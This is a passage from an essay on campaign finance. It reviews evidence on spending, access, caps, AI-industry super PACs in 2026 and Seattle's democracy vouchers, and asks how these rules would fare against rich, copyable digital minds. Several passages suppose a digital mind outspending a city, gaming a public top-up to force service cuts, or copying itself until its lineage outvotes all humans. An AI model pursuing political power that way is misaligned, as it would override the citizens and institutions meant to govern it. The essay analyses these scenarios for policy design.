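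Canadian or Australian judges could use their existing reasoning to accept a uniform spending cap on wealthy members, human or digital. It is less clear what they would do about a digital mind that dominated a campaign while spending little. In *Harper*, Bastarache worried that some people would lose a reasonable chance to be heard, and a flood of cheap messages could cause that as surely as expensive advertising. A legislature might then have to limit the number of messages or the use of a particular medium, as Britain does with broadcasting. The European judges upheld the British ban partly because they thought television and radio were still more influential than the internet. If digital minds campaigned mainly online, a court would have to reconsider that judgement, and a ban covering the internet would leave campaigners with far fewer alternatives than Animal Defenders International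 had.

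## Whether money buys influence and whether limits reduce it

Judges who disagree about spending limits also disagree about how money affects elections. In *Citizens United*, Kennedy trusted voters to judge a rich speaker's message for themselves. In *Harper*, Bastarache accepted without proof that a few wealthy groups could drown out everyone else. Social scientists have tested some of these assumptions.

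Money might bring influence by winning votes, securing meetings with officials, shaping which policies a government takes up, or determining who can afford to run for office. The evidence is much stronger for some of these routes than for others, and a law that closes one may leave the rest open. All the evidence concerns humans, so applying it to digital minds is an inference.

### Winning votes

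Candidates who spend more usually get more votes, but this is weak evidence that spending wins votes, because donors like to back likely winners. Experiments avoid this problem by having a campaign contact randomly chosen voters and comparing their choices with those of voters it didn't contact. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 studies of mail, phone calls, canvassing and advertising in the United States with nine new ones.

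Campaign contact with voters in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points in existing studies, or about one vote for every 800 people contacted. The 95% confidence interval ran from -0.29 to 0.55 points, so the true effect could easily be zero. Even the most optimistic estimate is one vote per 175 people. At $2 per contact, a vote would cost $1,600 on the average estimate and $350 on the optimistic one.

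Kalla and Broockman ran their own experiments with Working America, a group that sends canvassers to voters' doors. Canvassers gave some voters a political message and others an unrelated one, and both groups later answered long surveys that covered many other subjects. Visits in late August and early September 2016 increased support for the Democratic candidate for Senate in Ohio, but the effect had vanished by election day. The same group raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, so poor canvassing alone does not explain the Ohio result.

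Kalla and Broockman think party labels explain the difference. By the end of a general election, most voters know which party they prefer and have heard the main arguments from the news. Primaries and ballot measures lack these labels, and the average effects there were larger, at 4.5 points in primaries (with a very wide margin of error) and 3.2 points on ballot measures.

These experiments measure the effect of one more contact when the rest of the campaign carries on as usual. They can't show what would happen if one side had no money at all. Few of them test television or online advertising, on which campaigns spend a great deal of money.

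Researchers who compare whole campaigns find larger effects. Bekkouche, Cagé and Dewitte (2020), in *The Heterogeneous Price of a Vote*, collected candidates' accounts for French legislative elections from 1993 onwards and British general elections from 1997 onwards. They needed something that changed candidates' spending without changing their popularity, so they used a 1995 French law that banned donations from companies and other organisations. The next legislative election, in 1997, came unexpectedly. Within each party, the candidates who had relied most on these donations lost the most money and also lost support among voters.

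Raising a candidate's share of all spending in a district by one percentage point cost roughly €500 to €1,000 and was associated with a rise of 0.2 to 0.3 points in vote share. The price of one more vote ranged from €2 to €93, depending on the party, country and year, and was up to ten times higher for extreme parties than for others. In *The Price of a Vote*, Bekkouche and Cagé (2018) had earlier estimated it at about €6 in French legislative elections and €32 in municipal ones.

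The French and American results conflict less than they seem to, because French campaigns spend so little. French law caps each candidate's spending at €38,000 plus €0.15 per inhabitant, or €53,000 in a constituency of 100,000 people, and bans advertising on television and radio. In Ohio's 2026 Senate race, total spending passed $500 million, or more than $40 per inhabitant. Bekkouche and colleagues find that each extra euro wins fewer votes than the one before, so a campaign that has already reached everyone many times gains little by reaching them again.

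A low spending cap keeps campaigns in the range where extra money matters most. If one candidate can afford to reach the cap and another can't, a gap of €30,000 in France might change more votes than a gap of several million dollars in Ohio. A cap therefore works best when poorer candidates can also get close to it, which is one reason to combine it with public funding.

### Gaining access to officials

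The evidence that money gets people a meeting is stronger. For *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, Kalla and Broockman (2016) worked with CREDO, a liberal campaign group that asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. CREDO told a random third of the offices that the visitors were donors and told the rest only that they were constituents.

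According to Election Law Blog, only 2.4% of the offices that expected ordinary constituents (about three of 127) offered a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 12.5% of those that expected donors (about eight of 64). The exact ratio is uncertain because so few offices offered these meetings. Under a broader definition of senior officials, donors were three to four times as likely to get a meeting. Both groups had the same kind of visitors, so the difference must have come from the word "donor".

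None of them was a famous donor, and Kalla and Broockman suggest that big donors must get meetings far more easily. That is plausible, but they tested neither that claim nor whether a meeting changes how a legislator votes.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no advantage for donors who requested public records from municipalities in five states. But the law requires officials to answer such requests, whereas nobody has a right to a meeting with a member of Congress. Money may matter mainly where officials have little time and can choose whom to help, which is the kind of limited space Rawls had in mind.

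People can also gain access to legislators without donating. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of lobbying for foreign clients, explains that legislators favour people who can offer them electoral support or useful information about policy. A digital mind barred from donating could still offer plenty of information. A legislator with a small staff would have good reason to meet one that could explain a 900-page bill that afternoon.

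### Setting the agenda

Gilens and Page's study is the best-known evidence that governments follow the rich. They found no effect of median citizens' preferences on policy after controlling for the preferences of interest groups and of people at the 90th percentile of income. The government adopted about 18% of the changes that one in five of these richer people favoured, and about 45% of those that four in five favoured.

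Critics reply that rich and middle-income people usually want the same things. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of both groups took the same side on 1,594 of the study's 1,779 questions, or about 90%. On the other 185, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

A result that close to even is hard to reconcile with the view that the rich always win. But it doesn't show that middle-income citizens have influence, because they may get the policies they want only when people with influence already want the same ones. It is also unclear how much of this is due to money. People at the 90th income percentile are comfortable professionals who seldom make large political donations, and they may get the policies they want because they vote more often or resemble the people in office.

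The 90% agreement between rich and middle-income humans is the finding least likely to carry over to digital minds. Both groups of humans breathe the same air and worry about the same diseases. Digital minds might care much more about the price of electricity or the right to copy themselves, and much less about hospitals. If they disagreed with humans on half of all questions instead of a tenth, whose preferences prevailed would matter five times as often.

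Gilens and Page could study only questions that pollsters had asked, so their data would miss a proposal that legislators dropped before anyone heard of it. A legislator might drop a bill to avoid a $10 million advertising campaign, for example, and no one would then spend the money, so it would not appear in any record. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's leverage in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs.

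When industries do advertise, voters may not learn what the funder wants. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah who had "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, while another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Kennedy trusted voters to judge speakers for themselves, but that is less reassuring if an ad's message has nothing to do with its funder's purpose.

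### Deciding who can run

The best evidence on whether caps change who runs for office comes from Brazil, where a quirk in the law gave similar towns different limits. For the 2016 mayoral elections, each town's cap depended on the most that any candidate had spent there in 2012. The cap was 70% of that amount if it was more than R$142,857, and a flat R$100,000 otherwise. Both rules gave a cap of R$100,000 at the threshold, but officials then adjusted the caps based on 2012 spending for nearly four years of inflation and the flat cap for less than one. As a result, a town just above the threshold had a cap of about R$134,000, and a town just below it had a cap of about R$108,000.

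*Money and Politics* (Avis, Ferraz and colleagues, 2017) compared towns on either side of this line, which should have been alike in other respects. Where the cap was stricter, more candidates ran, they were less wealthy on average, and mayors were less likely to win re-election. The published version (Avis and colleagues, 2022) adds that candidates relied less on their own money, but reports no significant short-run improvement in policy, for example in health or education.

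The fall in re-election is good evidence against the worry that caps mainly protect the politicians who write them. A much lower cap could still protect them, by preventing challengers from becoming known at all. The lack of better policy doesn't support Rawls's claim that fairer politics tends to produce more just laws, though a single term may be too short to tell. But fair value also requires that people have a fair chance to hold office whatever their wealth, and the stricter caps seem to have helped with that.

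Large sums don't always scare off rivals. Bekkouche and colleagues found that when a French incumbent's spending rose, more challengers ran, and they spent more. Several wealthy American candidates also lost in 2026. Gioino (2026) reports in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'* that the biotech billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost the race for governor of Ohio after putting in an estimated $36 million, and that another billionaire, Rick Jackson, lost in Georgia. Both had still become their party's candidate, and few people without a fortune or rich backers get that far.

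### Money that moves to outside groups

Brazil has no equivalent of the American super PAC, so its caps were harder to avoid. In the United States in 2024, a donor could give a candidate at most $6,600 across the primary and general elections. But Elon Musk put about $290 million into federal elections that year, most of it through a super PAC he had founded. OpenSecrets, which compiles official filings, ranks him as the largest individual spender. The banking heir Timothy Mellon was next at about $197 million, followed by the casino owner Miriam Adelson at about $148 million.

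Spending by outside groups rose from roughly $340 million in 2008 to about $4.5 billion in 2024, according to OpenSecrets. Much of this money may be new, drawn in after *Citizens United* and *SpeechNow* removed the legal barriers. Candidates also raised more over the same period, so the growth doesn't prove that limits on candidates simply divert money to outside groups.

Comparisons between states help isolate the effect of those barriers. Nearly half the states had restricted election spending by corporations or unions before *Citizens United*. *The Business of American Democracy* (Klumpp, Mialon and Williams, 2016) compares state house elections in these states with those elsewhere, before and after the decision, and links the decision to a rise of about four percentage points in Republican candidates' chances of winning. If this is right, the old restrictions had not been easy to evade,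 since removing them would otherwise have changed little.

The French ban on company donations supports the same conclusion. Candidates who had depended on that money did not fully replace it and lost votes as a result. French law regulates all spending that aims to win votes and keeps political advertising off the air, so the money had few other places to go. How much money a limit diverts therefore depends heavily on what the law lets outsiders do.

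Outside spenders can also hide where their money comes from. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Intercept, which reported that the largest network of AI-industry super PACs had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

### AI-industry money in the 2026 midterms

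That network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation of AI and one national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. On the other side, Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from the AI company Anthropic. All this money came from humans and their companies, so it doesn't show how digital minds would spend theirs.

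*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) puts the super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, using figures from White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with around $100 million and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A separate count in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) put pro-AI groups' direct spending on candidates at more than $29 million in late October, excluding non-profits that need not name their donors.

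The table gives both networks' spending in some of the most closely watched races, from Sataua's and Stan's accounts.

| Race | Network | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Leading the Future | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Bores lost |
| New York 12th, Democratic primary | Public First | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
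| Montana 1st | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Lost, about 46% to 52% |
| Florida 25th | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida 25th | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future spent money to defeat Bores because he had co-written New York's AI safety law. He lost, even though Public First spent nearly twice as much to support him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. The industry may therefore have defeated Bores without gaining much on policy.

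A group can inflate its success rate by backing candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. In *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026), White reported that crypto and AI super PACs had supported the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive general-election races decided by the next morning. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side.

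Spending small sums on safe candidates may still buy influence. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) notes that crypto groups spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats. Such spending is unlikely to change the result in a safe seat, but it makes sense as a way to reward loyalty and gain access to the winner later.

Crypto groups did better in competitive primaries, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent supported winners. This fits Kalla and Broockman's finding that persuasion works better without party labels. But the groups chose which races to enter, so they may have picked strong candidates.

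The largest sum, more than $200 million, achieved the least. Gioino reports that Musk spent it to help elect Ken Paxton to the Senate from Texas, and that Paxton lost by about ten points. Spending that voters notice can become an argument against the candidate it supports. Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, ran an advertisement in which he stood before a wall of televisions playing Musk's attacks on him. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost on the same night that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

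One election can't show that money has no effect. Most of the largest spenders backed Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly, and Paxton might have lost by more without Musk. The Democrat Sherrod Brown lost his Ohio Senate seat in 2024, and Fairshake claimed credit. Two years later the crypto industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, and he won. Changes in the political mood probably mattered more than the money in both years.

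### A spender far richer than any studied

The digital mind with $20 million would dominate spending in a town election but could not match Musk's spending in a national one. No study covers a spender with, say, 100 times Musk's budget. Diminishing returns would limit what such a spender could gain in any single race, but less so across many races.

Suppose that the votes a spender gains in a district grow with the square root of the money spent, and that $1 million gains 10,000 votes. Then $100 million spent in one district gains 100,000 votes, at ten times the price per vote, while $100 million spread evenly over 100 districts gains a million votes at the original price. A spender who can enter every race at once therefore need not keep spending in any one race after extra votes there become expensive. The formula is only an illustration, and French returns to spending may be a poor guide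 to American ones.

A very rich digital mind could also spend more selectively. Kalla and Broockman report that Working America ran costly experiments early in the 2016 campaign to find out which kinds of voters it could persuade. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations, far more than the usual effect. They warn that findings like this could be flukes, and the method did not work everywhere. Few campaigns can afford such experiments, but a digital mind with cheap labour could run them in every district. It might also be more persuasive than human canvassers.

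Access to legislators would probably not become harder to buy as a spender grew richer. A legislator has the same number of hours however much money is in politics, so each meeting with a rich digital mind is one that someone else doesn't get. There is also no obvious limit to how many promising candidates a spender could support in primaries, long before most voters are paying attention.

Buying a whole media channel is even further from what the evidence covers. Kalla and Broockman think late advertising fails partly because voters have already learned what they want to know from the news. If so, the weakness of advertising doesn't show that owning the news would have little influence. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) compares American towns where cable companies had introduced the conservative channel Fox News with towns that did not yet have it. Between 1996 and 2000,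 the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in the towns with the channel. The shift was small, but it came from one new channel among many and would have been enough to decide the 2000 election.

News companies usually have to please their audiences to survive, which restrains their owners. An owner who could afford to lose money indefinitely would not face that restraint, though audiences could still leave. Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022, about 150 times what he spent on the 2024 elections. A cap on campaign spending would not have applied to the purchase, so a society that feared this kind of influence would need separate limits on who may own the media.

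## Whether equal public funding can offset private wealth

A spending cap limits what rich people can put into a campaign, while public funding gives everyone else more to spend. In the United States, public funding is one of the few remedies left to reformers, because *Buckley* allowed it but forbade most spending caps. All the evidence on public funding comes from human elections, so any conclusion about digital minds is an inference.

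### Grants, matching and vouchers

The simplest design is a flat grant, in which the government pays the same sum to every candidate who passes some test of support. It can instead pay parties according to their votes at the last election. Neither design requires citizens to do anything. But a flat grant gives a hopeless candidate as much as a popular one, and a grant based on past votes favours established parties.

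Under a matching scheme, the government adds public money to small private donations. Under a democracy voucher scheme, it gives each resident an equal amount of public money to assign to candidates.

Suppose one candidate for mayor has 100 supporters who can spare $100 each, and another has 900 supporters who can spare $10 each. The first raises $10,000 and the second $9,000. If the town adds $8 to every dollar donated, their totals become $90,000 and $81,000, so the candidate with nine times as many supporters still has less money. If the town instead gives each supporter a $100 voucher and they all give it to their candidate, the first candidate receives $10,000 in vouchers and the second receives $90,000. A flat grant would pay both candidates the same amount, however many supporters each had.

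### Patriot dollars and Cagé's €7

Bruce Ackerman, whose early voucher plan Estlund criticised, later developed a fuller version with the legal scholar Ian Ayres in *Voting with dollars* (2002). They propose giving every American voter a special credit card account containing fifty "Patriot dollars" for political campaigns. People could still donate their own money, but only through a "secret donation booth" modelled on the secret ballot. The donor would pay a public authority, which would pass the money on anonymously. Donors could tell a senator that they had given $5,000 but could not prove it. The authority would also disguise unusually large gifts, so that a sudden jump in a candidate's funds did not reveal the donor.

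Most reformers want full disclosure of who gave what, rather than anonymous donations. In *The Secret Refund Booth* (2006), Ackerman and Ayres reply that very few ordinary people look at the records. Kalla and Broockman found that donors have an advantage in getting meetings, which anonymity could well reduce. But anonymity would do nothing about independent expenditures, because a candidate can see who is advertising on television.

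The plan also has the authority issue more Patriot dollars to restore the balance if a surge of private money threatens to swamp the public money. Wertheimer and Edsall, in *Response to Voting with Dollars*, point out that the plan keeps more of the traditional approach than its authors suggest, including a ban on corporate contributions. Patriot dollars were therefore never meant to offset private wealth on their own.

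The economist Julia Cagé proposes strictly limiting private donations and having each citizen assign €7 of public money a year to a political party through their tax return. If someone makes no choice, the state divides their €7 according to the last election's results. This default means that all the money reaches parties even if few people choose, but it gives new parties little of the unassigned money. In *‘Patriot Dollars’ Put Money Where the Votes Are*, Ackerman and Ayres argue that tax day is the wrong point in the electoral cycle for such decisions, and that people should be able to give when a campaign catches their interest.

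### New York's matching funds

New York City runs the best-known matching scheme. The city gives participating mayoral candidates $8 for every dollar of the first $250 a resident donates, so a $10 donation is worth $90 and a $250 donation is worth $2,250. According to testimony from the City of New York, these candidates must accept spending limits and lower contribution limits, and may not take money from parties or political action committees.

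Public matching funds seem to spread donations more widely across New York City. *Donor Diversity Through Public Matching Funds* (2012) compared candidates for the city council, who could receive matching funds, with candidates for the state assembly, who could not. Nearly 90% of the city's small census areas had at least one small donor to a council candidate, against about 30% for the assembly. But an area counts even if it had only one donor, and the two kinds of election differ in other ways, such as how many candidates run.

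New York City's 2025 mayoral election is encouraging for public matching, but it also shows how much outside spending matching does not limit. In the Democratic primary, Zohran Mamdani received 28,978 donations averaging $88, or about $2.5 million before matching, and beat Andrew Cuomo, who was backed by nearly $27 million in outside spending (Citizens Union 2025). Over the whole city election cycle, outside groups spent a record $82.95 million, double the 2021 figure, according to a later Citizens Union (2025) report.

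### Seattle's democracy vouchers

Seattle was still the only city using vouchers in August 2025, according to *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* (Sundberg, 2025). Voters in Oakland, California, had approved a similar scheme in 2022, but the city had not funded it.

Seattle's voters approved the programme in 2015, and residents first used it in 2017. In a regular election year, the city sends every registered voter four $25 vouchers. Other residents who may lawfully donate, including permanent residents, can also receive them. Residents can give all four vouchers to one candidate or divide them among several, and can submit them by post, online or through a campaign worker. A property tax raised $3 million a year for the programme in its first decade.

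Candidates for mayor, city council and city attorney can exchange vouchers for campaign funds if they meet several conditions:

- They collect a set number of signatures and $10 donations from residents.
- They attend at least three debates before the primary and three before the general election.
- They accept lower limits on private donations.
- They accept a spending cap, which in 2021 was $400,000 for each of the two rounds of the mayoral election.

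The programme is popular with candidates. Sludge (2025) reports that 89% of candidates on general election ballots between 2017 and 2024 took part, as did every winner in 2025.

The table uses figures from the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*. Voucher counts for years before 2025 are the payments divided by $25.

| Year | Vouchers redeemed | Paid to candidates | Share of the money set aside |
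|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 46,000 | $1.1 million | 38% |
| 2019 | 98,000 | $2.5 million | 58% |
| 2021 | 136,000 | $3.4 million | 50% |
| 2023 | 91,000 | $2.3 million | 44% |
| 2024 (one seat) | 31,000 | $0.8 million | 43% |
| 2025 | 148,000 | $3.7 million | 41% |

Few eligible residents use their vouchers. Sundberg puts the share at 7.6% in 2021, the first year the program covered the mayoral race, and 4.7% in 2023. In 2025, the city mailed about 517,000 packets, and 45,773 people returned vouchers, slightly fewer than the roughly 48,000 in 2021. Candidates redeemed only 7.2% of the face value of the vouchers mailed in 2025.

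Indifference only partly explains the low use of vouchers. KNKX (2025) reports that the spending caps make it practically impossible for voucher use to rise much above 10%, because a candidate who reaches the cap can redeem no more. The budget also limits use, since the city set aside $9 million to honour vouchers mailed in 2025 with a face value of about $51.7 million. Seattle's residents therefore have an equal chance to assign public money early in the campaign, but they are not guaranteed $100 each.

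### The challenge in *Elster*

Two property owners, Mark Elster and Sarah Pynchon, sued Seattle, arguing that the tax forced them to pay for other people's political speech. They relied on a 2018 US Supreme Court decision that public employees who don't join a union can't be made to pay it fees. They also complained that popular candidates would receive more vouchers, so the scheme favoured majority views.

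Washington's Supreme Court unanimously rejected the challenge in *Elster v. City of Seattle*. Writing for the court, Gonzalez (2019) reasoned that the union fee tied individual workers to a particular group's message, whereas nobody would link a taxpayer to whatever a voucher paid for. He accepted that some candidates would receive more voucher money than others, but reasoned that residents made that choice and the city's rules favoured no viewpoint. Because the tax restricted nobody's speech, the city needed only a legitimate reason for it, and the US Supreme Court had already accepted in *Buckley* that public funding can enlarge political debate.

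The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2020. This settled the programme's constitutionality in Seattle, as the city's attorney said (City of Seattle, 2020), but a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent for other states.

### Who uses the vouchers

Researchers disagree about whether vouchers have made Seattle's donors more like its residents. In *Diversifying the Donor Pool*, McCabe and Heerwig (2019) compared voucher users with cash donors in the programme's first election. They concluded that vouchers had made the donor pool more egalitarian, although groups that already gave more than their share also used vouchers more.

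Yorgason (2024), in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, followed the same 146,626 registered voters through nine elections from 2005 to 2021. Participation rose in every group, but it rose more among people who were already overrepresented. The increase was 2.5 percentage points larger for white residents than for others. For scale, 8.8% of the panel took part in an average voucher year. The income gap was smaller, with Yorgason's model predicting about 117 new donors in the second-richest tenth of the panel for every 100 in the second-poorest.

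Both results can be true because poorer donors tended to switch from cash to vouchers, while richer ones kept giving cash. Suppose 100 rich and 20 poor people used to give cash. After the city introduces vouchers, the 20 poor donors switch to them, and 50 rich and 10 poor people who hadn't given before start using them too. Vouchers now look egalitarian, because poor people are 30 of the 80 voucher users and none of the 100 cash donors. But they are 30 of the 180 donors overall, which is one-sixth, the same share as before.

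Yorgason's method is better for judging what vouchers changed, because it includes the people who switched. Its panel is limited to people registered in the city for 16 years, which leaves out newcomers and young adults, though Yorgason finds similar gaps among people outside it. Even among frequent voters, the rich used vouchers more. This matters for fair value because Rawls compares people with similar motivation, and a gap among regular voters is harder to dismiss as a difference in interest.

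Making a donation free evidently doesn't remove every obstacle. In *If We Build It, Only Some Will Come*, Henderson and Han tested efforts to encourage people to use their vouchers. These efforts mainly reached people who were already active. Residents may not know the candidates, may not trust the scheme, or may never have had a visit from a campaign.

### Candidates, donations and outside spending

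The effects on candidates are larger. Griffith and Noonen (2022), in *The effects of public campaign funding*, compared how Seattle's council elections changed with how elections changed over the same period in other large cities in Washington and California. Subtracting the change elsewhere from the change in Seattle should remove trends that affected all the cities. They found that in the first two voucher elections:

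- the number of donors per race rose by 350%;
- total contributions rose by 53%;
- the number of candidates rose by 86%;
- incumbents did substantially worse.

The comparison can't completely isolate the vouchers' effect. Seattle began electing most council members by district in 2015, which may also have drawn in new candidates, and it cut its limit on private donations from $700 to $500 in 2017. Griffith and Noonen's estimates also suggest that vouchers replaced some private donations, but the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

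Private money still enters elections through outside groups. The city's *2025 Election Report* (Barnett, Grow and colleagues, 2026) shows that independent spending in citywide races rose from $1.25 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2021 and $3.4 million in 2025. In the 2025 mayoral race, outside groups spent $2.4 million and vouchers supplied $1.6 million.

Grimes (2025), in *In Seattle Elections, Dark Money Follows Competition, Not Democracy Vouchers*, uses data collected by Heerwig and Anna Campbell to argue that vouchers did not push that money out of candidates' accounts and into outside groups. Independent spending on mayoral races rose at least as fast in Oakland, San Diego and Spokane, which had no vouchers, as it did in Seattle. In a preliminary analysis that controlled for how competitive each race was, Heerwig found no effect of the programme.

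Grimes works for the Sightline Institute, which led the programme's design, but the comparison with other cities is still useful evidence. The control for competition is more doubtful. If vouchers make races closer, and close races attract outside money, holding competition constant hides one way vouchers raise outside spending. Grimes acknowledges that this may have happened. The extra spending would be a side effect of giving voters a real choice, but a poorer candidate would still face the advertisements it paid for.

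Seattle's rules are weakest when private spending surges. If outside spending against a candidate is high enough, the candidate can apply for release from the caps. Sundberg explains that the candidate may then raise more private cash but may not redeem more vouchers. The candidate therefore has to rely on private donors for any additional money, whereas Ackerman and Ayres would increase public funding.

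### The argument over renewal

In August 2025, 59% of those voting chose to renew the programme for ten years, with a property tax expected to raise $45 million. The official statements for and against renewal, published with King County's *Proposition No. 1*, cover most of the disagreement.

Opponents pointed out that the city had spent $6.4 million on administration between 2016 and 2023 to distribute $9.4 million. In 2025 it spent $1.9 million to distribute $3.7 million, or 52 cents for every dollar that reached a candidate. Much of the administrative spending goes to mailing and outreach, which would cost little more if many more people took part, so the ratio reflects low participation as well as waste. The opponents also said a candidate for mayor had hired consultants to gather vouchers and ended up with more vouchers than votes.

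Supporters answered that the tax costs a typical homeowner about $13 a year and that Seattle leads other major cities in the share of residents who donate. In 2015, only 1.7% of adults gave to a city campaign. The share of contributions to citywide council candidates that came from outside Seattle fell from 27% in 2015 to 11% in 2025. Supporters think it is better for candidates to depend on thousands of residents than on a few hundred donors, even if outside groups spend as much as before.

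The dispute is partly about what would count as success. The Seattle Times editorial board opposed renewal because vouchers had not limited independent spending, which no American city may limit directly. Critics who say outcomes haven't changed have a stronger case when it comes to who runs for office. Yorgason finds that candidates in the voucher years resembled earlier ones in age, sex, race and income, and still earned far more than the median resident. Incumbents' losses, however, count in favor of vouchers, because a fair chance to hold office requires that challengers can win. Yorgason notes that researchers have not yet rigorously studied how vouchers affect corporate influence.

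Both sides can cite Seattle's 2025 mayoral race. Katie Wilson, who had never held office, raised $1.02 million, 78% of it from vouchers, and beat the incumbent, Bruce Harrell, by about 2,000 votes. Her campaign manager credited the voucher programme. But Harrell also raised $487,000 from vouchers, and the race was so close that many things could have changed the result.

### One spender against a city

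Suppose a city gives each of its 500,000 residents a $100 voucher, and a digital mind spends $200 million of its own on independent advertising. If every resident uses the voucher, they assign $50 million, a quarter of what the digital mind spends. If only 7.2% use it, as in Seattle in 2025, they assign $3.6 million, and the digital mind outspends them by about 56 to 1.

A top-up in the spirit of Ackerman and Ayres would raise the value of each voucher until residents spend *k* dollars of public money for each private dollar. Let *P* be private spending, *N* the number of residents, and *u* the share of voucher value they use. Each voucher must be worth *kP* ÷ (*N* × *u*).

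| Target | Voucher per resident at full use | Voucher per resident at 7.2% use | Cost of redeemed vouchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No top-up | $100 | $100 | $50 million or $3.6 million |
| Equal to private spending | $400 | $5,600 | $200 million |
| Twice private spending | $800 | $11,100 | $400 million |

Low use doesn't make the top-up cheaper, because the city has to redeem $200 million in vouchers however many people use them, and fewer users means larger vouchers. Seattle's new voucher tax would take 44 years to raise that sum. A city that issued $5,600 vouchers expecting 7.2% of people to use them would owe $2.8 billion if everybody did, and vouchers that large would surely be used more often. Cagé's default rule would avoid this uncertainty by distributing a fixed sum regardless of how many people choose.

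Matching the total would also leave the candidates unequal, because some residents will give their vouchers to the candidate the digital mind supports. If the vouchers split evenly, both sides gain the same amount and the $200 million gap remains, however large the top-up. If 60% of voucher money goes to the opponent, the city would have to distribute $1 billion, or $2,000 per resident, to close the gap.

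However, equal spending may be the wrong target, because campaign money has diminishing returns. If all the vouchers were used and split evenly, the opponent would have $25 million, or $50 per resident, more than all sides combined spent per resident in Ohio's 2026 Senate race. At Seattle's rate of voucher use, the opponent would have about $3.60 per resident, several times the legal limit for a French parliamentary candidate. That might not be enough, since French candidates don't have to be heard over $200 million of advertising. But vouchers could still give a poor candidate a serious chance of being heard, even if spending remained far from equal.

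An automatic top-up would also let a rich spender control part of the public budget. With a target of two public dollars for each private one, every $1 million the digital mind spent would cost taxpayers $2 million. The rule might discourage it from spending, since its opponents would gain too, but a mind that wanted the city to cut other services could spend money to force those cuts. The city could cap the public money at, say, $100 million, but the top-up would stop growing once private spending passed $50 million. Estlund's vouchers avoid the problem by making the buyer pay the subsidy, but a spender can bypass the vouchers by advertising independently.

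American law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court has struck down Arizona's extra grants to candidates facing heavy private spending. Ackerman and Ayres's version is easier to defend, since the extra money would go to all voters, who could give it to either side. A court might still decide that their plan penalised a digital mind for speaking.

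## Equal shares when members can be copied

Elections give every citizen one vote, voucher schemes give every resident the same sum, and a lottery for an assembly gives everyone one ticket. These shares stay equal only while nobody can create new members at will. Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, calls this the "Copy or Vote Paradox". He imagines a self-aware machine that has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, in which the US Supreme Court described having children as a basic civil right. The machine claims the right to copy itself, and its copies ask to count towards seats in Congress and later to vote. Granting both the right to copy and the right to political representation would overwhelm the system, so the government would have to refuse one of them.

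Bostrom and Shulman similarly argue that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

### The share held by one lineage

A lineage is an original digital mind together with all the copies descended from it. If a polity divides something equally among its members, and a lineage of N minds lives alongside H other members, the lineage's share is:

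N ÷ (H + N)

In a polity of one million humans and one digital mind, the digital mind has about a millionth of the votes. If its lineage grows to nine million minds, the lineage has nine million of the ten million votes, or 90%. Every human still has one vote, but the lineage can outvote all of them together. It would also fill an average of 90 seats in a 100-seat assembly drawn by lot.

As with a basic income, the effect of copying on vouchers depends on how the polity pays for them. If it promises every member $100, the lineage's growth raises the bill from $100 million to $1 billion. A budget of $200 million would run out after two million members had used their vouchers, and digital minds could easily use theirs before humans do. If the polity instead divides a fixed pool of $100 million, the money can't run out, but each member's voucher shrinks from $100 to $10.

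### When copying pays

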